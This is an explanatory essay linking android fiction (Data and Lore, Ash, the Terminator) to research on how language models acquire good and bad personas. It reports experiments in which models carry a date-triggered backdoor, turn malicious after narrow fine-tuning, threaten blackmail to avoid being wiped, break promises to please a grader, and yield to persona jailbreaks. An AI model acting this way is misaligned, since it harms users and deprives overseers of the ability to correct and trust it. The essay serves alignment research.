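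In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the good Terminator's aims. Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, which in this case contained only benevolent aims. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it took up the killer Terminator's aims instead.

The fine-tuning examples didn't include the killer's aims, and a developer who read every example would have found nothing to object to. The model must have learned those aims in pretraining, along with their link to 1984. Fine-tuning taught it which character to play, and the date determined which film's version of that character it played.

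This fits Nardo's suspicion that training a model to play a good character makes its opposite easier to elicit, but here the opposite is a specific character tied to a specific date, which the model had learned about from writing about the films. A model trained on no text about the first film would have had no basis for turning murderous when the year was 1984.

We can infer little about everyday use from this result. An ordinary assistant hasn't been trained on the Terminator's aims, so a user's mention of 1984 should not change its behavior. The model's answer can also be considered accurate, since the Terminator does want to kill Sarah Connor in 1984. A model fine-tuned on Walter's aims might not change in this way, because no film shows a year in which Walter himself is the killer.

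### Helpful and dismissive characters together

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a model on good and bad characters at once, all of them human. The researchers had a language model write 8,000 very short stories about someone who asks for help. The helper is polite and useful in half of the stories, and dismissive and useless in the rest. When told not to do something, the useful helpers start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers chose pointless habits because a model that brings up bees for no reason almost certainly learned to from the stories.

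After fine-tuning the model Kimi-K2.6 on all the stories, the researchers tested it in ordinary conversations. The Assistant showed the useful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with the habits swapped, in case the bee habit was easier to learn than the crow habit.

Then they gave the same model a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) telling it to be dismissive, and it mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit. The model had learned both habits, and which one it showed depended largely on the persona it was playing. The pattern mostly held in a model without post-training, once sample dialogues had set up a helpful or unhelpful persona.

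If the same thing happens with Data and Lore, an assistant would learn more from Data, whom it resembles, than from Lore, but it could still act like Lore if someone asked for a persona like his. The 10% is a reason for some caution, because the Assistant also picked up a little from characters unlike itself.

A helpful manner can come with bad habits too. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories. In 100 of them, a helper gives good advice at first but, after being insulted, slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. David treats Holloway much the same way in *Prometheus*.

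The fine-tuned Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who turned rude, and in none with a user who stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was under 1%. Those 100 were fewer than 2% of all the stories, but they were enough to cause this behavior, probably because the helpers in them were otherwise so much like the Assistant. Ash, who is polite, may therefore be a worse influence than Lore or Ultron, who sneer at people.

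The Assistant could acquire traits that the stories only hinted at. In one set, the helpers' body language suggested that they disliked working on spreadsheets, though they never said so and gave good advice about them. Before training, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 36% of the time. That fell to 16% after training on these stories and rose to 66% after training on stories that hinted at the opposite preference. Plot summaries and reviews contain many such hints, such as the remark that David looks disappointed when Weyland says he has no soul.

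Non-moral resemblances can matter too. When helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts, the Assistant showed the habit of helpers from universities like Yale and Cambridge 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those from less prestigious universities. Walter's American accent might also make him seem more or less like the Assistant.

A model wrote these stories for the research, and they have no real plots. Training on them shows how a small, concentrated set of stories affects an already trained assistant. A few thousand fan pages scattered through pretraining may have a different effect.

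### How bad code makes a bad character

Earlier in 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 insecure answers to programming requests, and it began to recommend enslaving humans. They named this effect emergent misalignment. It is odd that training on one narrow habit changes any other behavior, and much stranger that training on insecure code made a model malicious.

Marks and colleagues explain this by considering what sort of character would give such an answer. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably careless, malicious or joking, so each training example makes the model more likely to portray the Assistant as one of those characters.

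This could work quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% probability of being a careful programmer and a 1% probability of being a malicious one. The careful programmer leaves a security hole in one program out of 50, and the malicious one in half of its programs. A single insecure program then raises the probability of the malicious programmer from 1% to about 20%. A second raises it to 86%, and a third to over 99%.

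Real models change much less than that. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 pieces of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model grade the answers. The misalignment rate was 17% to 35%, depending on the model and the subject, compared with at most 0.5% for models fine-tuned on sound advice in the same subjects. The harmful advice clearly caused the difference, but most answers were still acceptable.

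The size of the effect also varies between experiments. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no misalignment in two models after training on incorrect advice, but a great deal after training on answers written in an "Evil" character. One of the two models was Llama 3.1 8B, and a version of it showed misalignment in 23% to 27% of Vetter's tests. The kind of bad advice probably matters, because a mistake is weaker evidence of malice than a villain's speech.

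Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training harms a model's answers to some questions more than others. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before that training, so some of the pattern was already there. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the spread of a trained persona to new subjects often follows a regular curve. An unsafe persona spread further when the researchers altered only a model's earlier layers, while a flattering persona spread about equally whichever layers they altered.

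### The villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the bad character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after training on bad answers. They then artificially increased the activity of each one to see whether the model misbehaved, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

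The strongest feature was one the researchers call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they turned it up in a normal GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they turned it down in the misaligned models, much of the misbehaviour went away. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and one responds to fan fiction about pop-culture franchises.

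Wang and colleagues conclude that a model learns bad characters in pretraining and that narrow training on wrong answers strengthens them, because such characters make the wrong answers easier to predict. The feature also gives early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

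Wang and colleagues gave rewards for bad answers to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the model sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or mentioned DAN, the rebellious character from the 2023 jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues (2025) generalised the approach with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing a model along a vector brings out the trait, and the model's activity shifts along the same vector whether the cause is a prompt or further training. The evil vector breaks down into simpler parts, including insults and psychological manipulation. Ash would score low on insults and high on manipulation, which is a reason to look at the parts separately.

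### Where the villain comes from

Vetter and colleagues repeated Wang's search in their four open models. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single villainous feature gave a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with the 35% that harmful advice had produced. To try to trace the harmful features to their source, they checked which of a million web pages from a public collection activated them most. Many of the top pages were political blogs and opinion posts. Others were fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, with recurring themes of villainy and domination.

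This is the most direct evidence so far that fan writing about villains helps form the bad character inside a language model, but it is only a correlation. The public collection is a substitute for training data that the developers keep secret, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

Vetter and colleagues therefore tested whether the pages could turn a model bad. They cleaned up 1,000 of the best matches, paired each with a suitable question, and fine-tuned the model on them. In a second version, another model wrote new questions and answers that were only inspired by the pages. The table compares the results for Gemma 3 27B with the rates for medical advice.

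| What the model trained on | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Sound medical advice | 0% |
| Subtly harmful medical advice | 35.0% |
| Tidied human-written pages that match the villain feature | 4.6% |
| New questions and answers inspired by those pages | 10.4% |
| New questions and answers inspired by random pages | 4.0% |

The human-written pages hardly made the model worse, and at the setting in the table they left about a third of its answers incoherent. The new questions and answers worsened it more and kept its answers coherent. Their style explains part of the effect, since even random pages gave 4%, but the villainous content added more.

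Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning doesn't create a new persona but attaches one learned in pretraining to the Assistant role. A page about Lore adds to what a model can portray, but the Assistant's behavior changes only if something connects Lore's conduct with the Assistant. Answers written in the Assistant's format do that far better than an encyclopedia article. However, the human-written pages failed to change the behavior of a model that had already finished post-training, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of villain stories earlier in training.

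### Playing a part and losing one's own

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether language models that play a character come to treat what the character says as true. The researchers found an internal direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. Training a model to play characters barely changed that direction, with a similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means no change. Emergent misalignment changed it much more, lowering the similarity to about 0.58.

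A model that plays a villain on request therefore seems to keep its own view of the world, while a misaligned one partly loses it. The distinction isn't sharp, because in a larger model, more intensive training to play a character from another era began to weaken the model's grasp of modern facts.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, found that misaligned models also give fragmented accounts of who they are, and that their ability to recognise their own writing falls to about chance. Training a model beforehand to recognise its own writing made it more resistant to misalignment, even though that training has nothing to do with ethics. Vetter and colleagues found something similar inside a misaligned Llama model. When they amplified a feature for claims to be an assistant, the model's misalignment rate fell from 23% to under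 2%.

Unlike these models, Data in "Descent" knew who he was and lacked only his ethical program. The models seem to lose their sense of the role they are playing along with their good behavior, and restoring the role brings back much of that behavior.

### Consultants at one end, ghosts at the other

The Assistant Axis measures how firmly a model is playing the Assistant. To find it, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for every role and for the plain Assistant. The axis runs from the average of all the roles to the Assistant's average.

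It is also close to the main way in which the roles differ. Bards, ghosts and leviathans are at one end, and reviewers and consultants are at the other, next to the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues sorted personality traits instead of roles, calm, methodical and conscientious were at the Assistant's end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the opposite end. The first group fits Data fairly well, and the second fits Lore. But Ash is calm and methodical too, so a position near the Assistant's end doesn't rule out a character like his.

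The axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two models that had only been pretrained towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters and acquires its identity as an AI only later. If so, Star Trek's Data has less influence on it than the many patient tutors do. *Story Imprinting* supports this inference, since its Assistant picked up habits from stories that contained no AIs.

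Lu and colleagues also used the axis as a restraint. They measured where the Assistant normally sits and set a minimum there. Whenever the model's activity falls below the minimum, the program raises it again:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's internal activity at one layer, *v* is the axis, *h*·*v* is the activity's position along it, and *τ* is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 8 unchanged.

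They tested this on jailbreaks that ask a model to take on a harmful persona, which had worked between 65% and 89% of the time. The restraint cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without making the models worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. It is the closest thing in these experiments to Bishop's inhibitor, because it works whatever the user asks for. Unlike Bishop's inhibitor, which blocks a class of actions, it blocks a drift in character, so it would not stop a villain who stayed near the Assistant's end.

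Lu and colleagues saw little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations were short. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models from 10 organisations through long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Some drifted almost at once, others after dozens of steps, and one barely at all. The drift was much milder than malice and showed mainly in the models' tone and in how they described themselves.

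*Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that a model may switch from the Assistant to a role using some of the same internal mechanisms it uses to switch from answering questions to telling a story. If this is correct, a model that plays Lore in a chat is doing something close to writing a scene for him.

### A bully in a school play

The explanation of emergent misalignment suggests a remedy. If bad behaviour changes the Assistant because of what it implies about the Assistant's character, a developer can keep the behaviour and change what it implies. Suppose the user in the invented example above had asked for a security hole, perhaps for a class on security. A careful programmer would then be as likely as a malicious one to supply it, so the malicious programmer's share would stay at 1%.

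Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a training method. They start each training example with a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when the model is used. In a harmless trial, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish training examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

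The same idea worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three sets of examples that make models misaligned: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and a taste for unpopular art and music. In each case, an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced the misalignment. The models still learned the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code, but mostly stopped talking like villains. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole during training.

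Anthropic's analogy is a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully. Most writing about evil androids already presents their behavior as part of a role. If a model reads the label "evil twin" before an account of Lore's crimes, the label already accounts for them. On this reasoning, an assistant should learn less bad behavior from a villain whom everyone calls a villain than from a bad act that passes without comment. Vetter's human-written pages hardly harmed the models, which is at least compatible with this reasoning.

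Tan and colleagues tested instructions in fine-tuning, though, and a label in an encyclopedia may work less well. Some of these stories also lack such a label. Nobody calls Ash a villain in the first part of *Alien*, and a model trained only on the subtitles gets his helpful remarks long before the explanation.

Tan and colleagues found another weakness in the method. The right system prompt could still bring out the bad behaviour, even if it only described how the model writes code and didn't mention malice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined this more closely and found the same fault in two other remedies, mixing good examples with the bad and training on good examples afterwards. Models that misbehaved 0% of the time on the standard tests could still misbehave when something in the conversation resembled their bad training data.

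That also qualifies Wang and colleagues' finding that a little training on harmless examples quickly cures a model. Afterwards, the model can pass every ordinary test and still show the bad character in particular situations. The model that played the good Terminator likewise behaved well until a prompt mentioned 1984.

### Villains played badly

The bad character has been easy to bring back so far, but training can also make a model worse at playing one. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 versions of leading models to act out scenes as 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a description of the character and the scene.

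| Level | Characters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good people | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Another language model scored each performance. It started from 5 points, subtracted half a point for every point of inconsistency with the character, subtracted more for the worst lapse, and added a small bonus for longer dialogues. Scores fell at each level, but most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists. The further drop from egoists to outright malicious characters was slight.

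They also replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept the scene tense and the rulers subtle. A model with this weakness might manage Ultron's rages well enough but would make Ash's hostility obvious from his first scene.

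Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. They point to the Claude models, which are known for strong safety training. These ranked between 10th and 16th of the 18 models at playing villains, although they ranked near the top for general conversation. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places, so saying that the most safety-trained models play villains worst overstates the result. The scores for individual traits are also mixed. Loyal heroes lost more points on average than cruel villains, even though no safety training discourages loyalty.

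Comparing different companies' models can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in many other ways. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. It found that the gap between moral and immoral characters grows substantially in the late stage of post-training that aligns a model with its developers' wishes. This stage lowers the probability of the words needed to play an immoral character.

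Post-training can therefore weaken a model's ability to play the bad twin as well as its tendency to act like him. It doesn't seem to erase the ability, since the same researchers narrowed the gap considerably without retraining, by boosting the suppressed traits while the model generated text.

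## 2026: training on stories of well-behaved machines

Most of the 2025 experiments changed assistants that had already finished pretraining, so they couldn't show how text about AI affects a model during pretraining. To test this, researchers have to train a model from scratch several times, changing only the text about AI in its training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Alignment Pretraining*.

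### What the four models read

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining.

The researchers trained one model on unfiltered web text and another on the same text with most of the discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which are texts that one language model writes to train another. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and they showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

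The keyword filter removed any page that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, and any page that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "evil". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, including plenty that was harmless. One removed article covered a public discussion of military ethics and mentioned a robot that looks for land mines.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, basing 2,671 on articles and podcasts about AI safety and the rest on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions test whether the training also affects the models' choices in situations the documents didn't cover.

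The table gives the misalignment rate, the share of answers in which the model chose the harmful or disloyal option. In the tests after post-training, the system prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
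| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%. The 45% and 51% scores are close to that, so they are better evidence that the models had no firm preference than that they had turned bad. The 9% score is far from chance, and the rate was just as low on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

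All four models had the same post-training, and the good examples still made a large difference afterwards. Oddly, the model with bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a model with a clear picture of Lore might be easier to steer away from him than one with only a vague idea.

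That didn't work in another version, where the researchers saved the bad examples for the last 1% of pretraining and used about a tenth as many. The misalignment rate on the article questions rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after post-training. Good examples added at the same point lowered the rate to 1%, and to 9% after post-training.

### The bad option, considered and rejected

The instructions for the synthetic documents were to explain what the AI did, why it did it and why it would not do the alternative. The good documents therefore often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. Vision's last conversation with Ultron follows the same pattern. He hears the case against humanity, accepts part of it and still refuses to give up on people. Bishop's promise that he cannot harm a human doesn't fit this pattern, because it leaves him nothing to decide.

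The bad documents also had the AI explain why it passed over the good option, so that form can't account for the whole effect. Nobody trained a model on good documents that left out the rejected option, so it isn't clear how much weighing the options added to the example of good behavior.

The filtered model's training data contained hardly any AIs making such decisions, good or bad. Tice and colleagues think the model probably hadn't learned the considerations that might lead an AI to deceive people. Its answers on a personality test were also closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, as if it had learned little about how an AI would behave. Filtering helped, but it added little once a model had been trained on good examples. The two together gave a rate of 4% on the article questions, compared with 9% for good examples alone. After post-training, the rates were 7% and 9%.

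The researchers tried two collections of long stories in midtraining, and both did much worse than direct descriptions, which cut the rate to 2% in a model with the same filtered text. One collection contained 5,219 rewritten public-domain works, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy, steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by a special marker instead of a name. This second collection helped somewhat when the prompt told the model that it was the being in the stories, so the model seems to have associated the good behavior with that character.

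The direct descriptions also included science fiction passages and film plot summaries, so fiction itself wasn't the problem. But the direct descriptions were much shorter, averaging about 740 tokens (total tokens divided by number of texts), compared with 12,000 for a story about the virtuous being and 169,000 for a rewritten classic. In a text as long as a novel, most of the words are about scenery, plot and other people. Tice and colleagues also point out that the stories rarely involved high stakes and that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a river journey to a question about deceiving developers.

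### Stories that give reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues had more success with fiction. They were trying to correct Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

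The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared it for a situation like this, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. A scenario about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, but much more often when it had a randomly chosen name, so its good behavior depended partly on playing the character called Claude.

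To change what the model expected of AIs in general, the researchers trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. They also added about 12,000 stories, roughly 30 million tokens, in which the narrator describes what the character thinks and feels. The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult exchanges. Many of the stories were about ordinary conversations with users, and none was specifically about blackmail.

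Adding the stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A large, carefully made mixture of documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Anthropic relies on additional training to lower that rate further.

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from another part of the same work, which used no stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 dilemmas in which the assistant did the right thing, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. They got an equally good result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice.

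### Why the stories worked in one case and not the other

The stories that helped were written for the purpose and averaged about 2,500 tokens, a fifth of the length of even the shorter stories that failed. A larger share of each was probably about the AI's own thinking. In the rewritten classics, the AI was often somebody else's companion, so a reader could learn that it was loyal without learning why.

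The models were different too. Claude Sonnet 4 is far more capable than a model with 6.9 billion parameters and may be better at drawing a general lesson from a particular story. The tests also differed. A two-option question tests which action a model considers fitting for an AI. In the blackmail test, the model can read messages, reason and act, so a story about how an AI thinks might help more there.

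The narrated reasons may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic used the stories alongside documents about the constitution, and the researchers say that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have been enough. Settling the question would require training the same model on the same stories with and without the inner monologue.

### The case for good role models

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training refines a character the model learned in pretraining. Their theory, the persona selection model, offers one possible explanation for why training on stories of well-behaved machines works. Under this theory, anything the model learns about the Assistant, from a sample conversation or a plain statement, can change how it plays that character. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds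 in German. The model had seen no examples of Pangolin's responses, but it answered in German when told to be Pangolin.

A model can likewise learn what to expect of the Assistant from stories about AIs. Marks and colleagues worry that many of the best-known AIs in fiction are bad role models. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the line with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded it.

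They therefore want developers to add stories in which AIs behave admirably, especially AIs with traits that fictional characters seldom have, such as real uncertainty about their own nature and comfort with being switched off or modified. The androids show a little of this. Vision admits that he might be a monster. Bishop asks Ripley to disconnect him, but that is different from accepting that other people may decide to switch him off.

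*Story Imprinting* notes a possible conflict with this theory, since its Assistant picked up the habits of human characters while still identifying as an AI. A story about how one person talks isn't obviously evidence about a different character, but the model seems to generalize as if similar characters share even arbitrary habits. One test used a sarcastic character who liked lists and finished in French. The more of this character's features the researchers gave a persona, the more the persona tended to show the character's other habit.

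### Is the character all there is?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the underlying model is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off to pursue its own goals. At the other, the model runs characters as an operating system runs programs, and only the characters have goals.

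Other possibilities fall in between. Post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to show and could in effect pursue a goal that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged. Or the Assistant might be sincere but belong to a story that leads to a bad outcome. Data doesn't intend to betray La Forge when "Descent" begins, and a viewer who studied only his character would not have predicted the betrayal.

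An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that training can affect more than the Assistant's own lines. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model made the coin land on the puzzle's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the version without post-training usually treated the two sides about equally. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which picture is right.

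The answer determines how much stories about good androids can do to make a model safer. If the model has no goals beyond those of the Assistant character, making that character more like Data or Vision should make the system safer, but if training also creates goals outside the character, the model could play Data well and still pursue them.

### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, has a model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. Both get the same scores as long as the grader's scores match what the developers want.

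In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders prefer by training twin copies of one model on different synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

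They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's behavior had come to depend much more on its belief about what the grader wanted. The late version could look more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on that belief. OpenAI gave these versions no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

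A reward-seeking model behaves well only while it believes the right people are grading it, so its good conduct is unreliable, like Lore's eagerness to please in "Datalore". Stories about honest androids might not fix this, because the model could learn from them that graders like honesty, and stop being honest when it meets a grader who doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

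Such a model may be playing a character, since people who tell the boss what he wants to hear are common in fiction and in life. It may instead have learned a general rule about scoring well that applies whichever character it plays. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures what the model does in response to its beliefs about the grader, which would look the same either way.

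### How long the lesson lasts

Later training can erase the benefit of good examples. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on synthetic documents that link being a good AI with compassion. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

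The models in the *Alignment Pretraining* study, by contrast, kept their misalignment rates through almost 1.9 million further conversations about unrelated subjects. The difference is most likely due to the amount of text. The compassion documents totaled about 5 million tokens, and the good examples hundreds of millions, even in the smallest version.

A few contrary examples can do more damage than many unrelated ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), models worked as dispatchers for trading ships. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of principles even when it costs more. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

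When 164 of those examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before. After reinforcement learning, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit. A model can therefore state and endorse the good character's beliefs without acting like him.

Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning, and the models followed those two only some of the time. They followed them less often when the earlier documents described the rules but never showed a dispatcher applying them. A developer who wanted a model to learn from Data would therefore need to show him making decisions as well as explain his principles.

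### Four ways to treat a pair of twins

A developer preparing training text about Data and Lore could leave it unchanged, filter out Lore, label each brother as good or bad, or add retellings that explain Data's choices.

Labelling is the oldest method of changing what pretraining teaches about good and bad text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate pretraining text for faults such as falsehoods, offensive comments and bad code. The model then learned to predict each piece of text together with its rating, so developers could later request text with a good rating. This method, called conditional training, reduced undesirable output up to tenfold. According to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), it worked better overall than the alternatives, including filtering, although filtering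 did better on a programming test.

Conditional training keeps the bad text and labels it, so that the model learns to recognise it. With android stories, the hard part would be choosing the labels. If the label follows the character, Data's lines in "Descent" are labelled good even when he is preparing to operate on La Forge. If an automatic scorer checks for offensive language, it will pass most of what Ash says before he is exposed.

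### Lore's offer

In "Datalore", Lore offers to help Data become more human, and Data says he must report the offer to his captain. The scene closely resembles one of the textbook questions in the *Alignment Pretraining* test, in which an AI discovers an unreviewed way to improve itself and can either go ahead or tell its overseers and wait. No one has trained a model on the four versions of this scene, so what follows is prediction.

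If the developer leaves the text alone, the model will probably learn to write both brothers well. It will also learn that Data reports the offer, but the scene gives little indication why. He could be loyal or prudent, or just following a rule. The scene is a tiny part of the training text, so its effect on the Assistant would probably be slight.

Filtering out Lore would also remove Data's refusal, because it is Lore's offer that Data refuses. A filter like the one in the experiment removes whole pages, and pages that describe Lore as evil usually describe Data too. A model trained without them would probably play Lore less well and might be a little less inclined to behave like him, but it would also lose an example of a machine turning down something it badly wanted.

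If the text were labelled good or bad, the model would still learn both sides of the exchange, and a request for good text should favour Data's reply. Lore's offer might be mislabelled as good because he sounds generous. Even with correct labels, anyone could probably still bring Lore out by asking for bad text, much as a reminder of the bad training data brought back the bad behaviour in *Conditional misalignment*.

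A retelling would supply the reasons that the episode leaves out. For example:

> Data wanted what Lore was offering more than anything else, and he considered saying yes. But he could not tell what else Lore might change. Afterwards he might no longer be able to judge whether the change had been a mistake, and the people who depended on him would have had no say in it. He still wanted to be human, but he told Lore that he would report the conversation to the captain, and he did.

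This version is short, and nearly all of it is about the decision. Data takes the bad option seriously, gives his reasons for rejecting it and then acts on them. Of the four treatments, this one seems most likely to improve how the Assistant handles an offer like Lore's while leaving the model just as able to write Lore.

The retelling would have to give Data good reasons. If he reported the offer only because Picard was sure to find out, the model would learn that the reason to be honest is the risk of getting caught. One retelling would also have very little effect. The *Alignment Pretraining* study used an average of about 2,800 good documents for each question, so a developer would need thousands of variations, most of them about other machines and other temptations. Some should call the character only "an AI", because the model might apply a lesson about Data only to Data, just as some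 of Claude's good conduct was tied to the name Claude.

| Treatment | Predicted ability to write Lore | Predicted response to an offer like his |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the text | Strong | Little change |
| Filter out Lore | Weaker | Slightly better, with less understanding of the temptation |
| Label each brother | Strong, especially on request for bad text | Better while the good label is in use |
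| Add retellings with reasons | Strong | Best of the four, unless later training rewards the opposite |

Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from start to finish at about $35,000, so four would cost about $140,000. To check both columns, a researcher would ask each model for Lore's speech and then offer it an improvement its developers had not approved, without mentioning androids.
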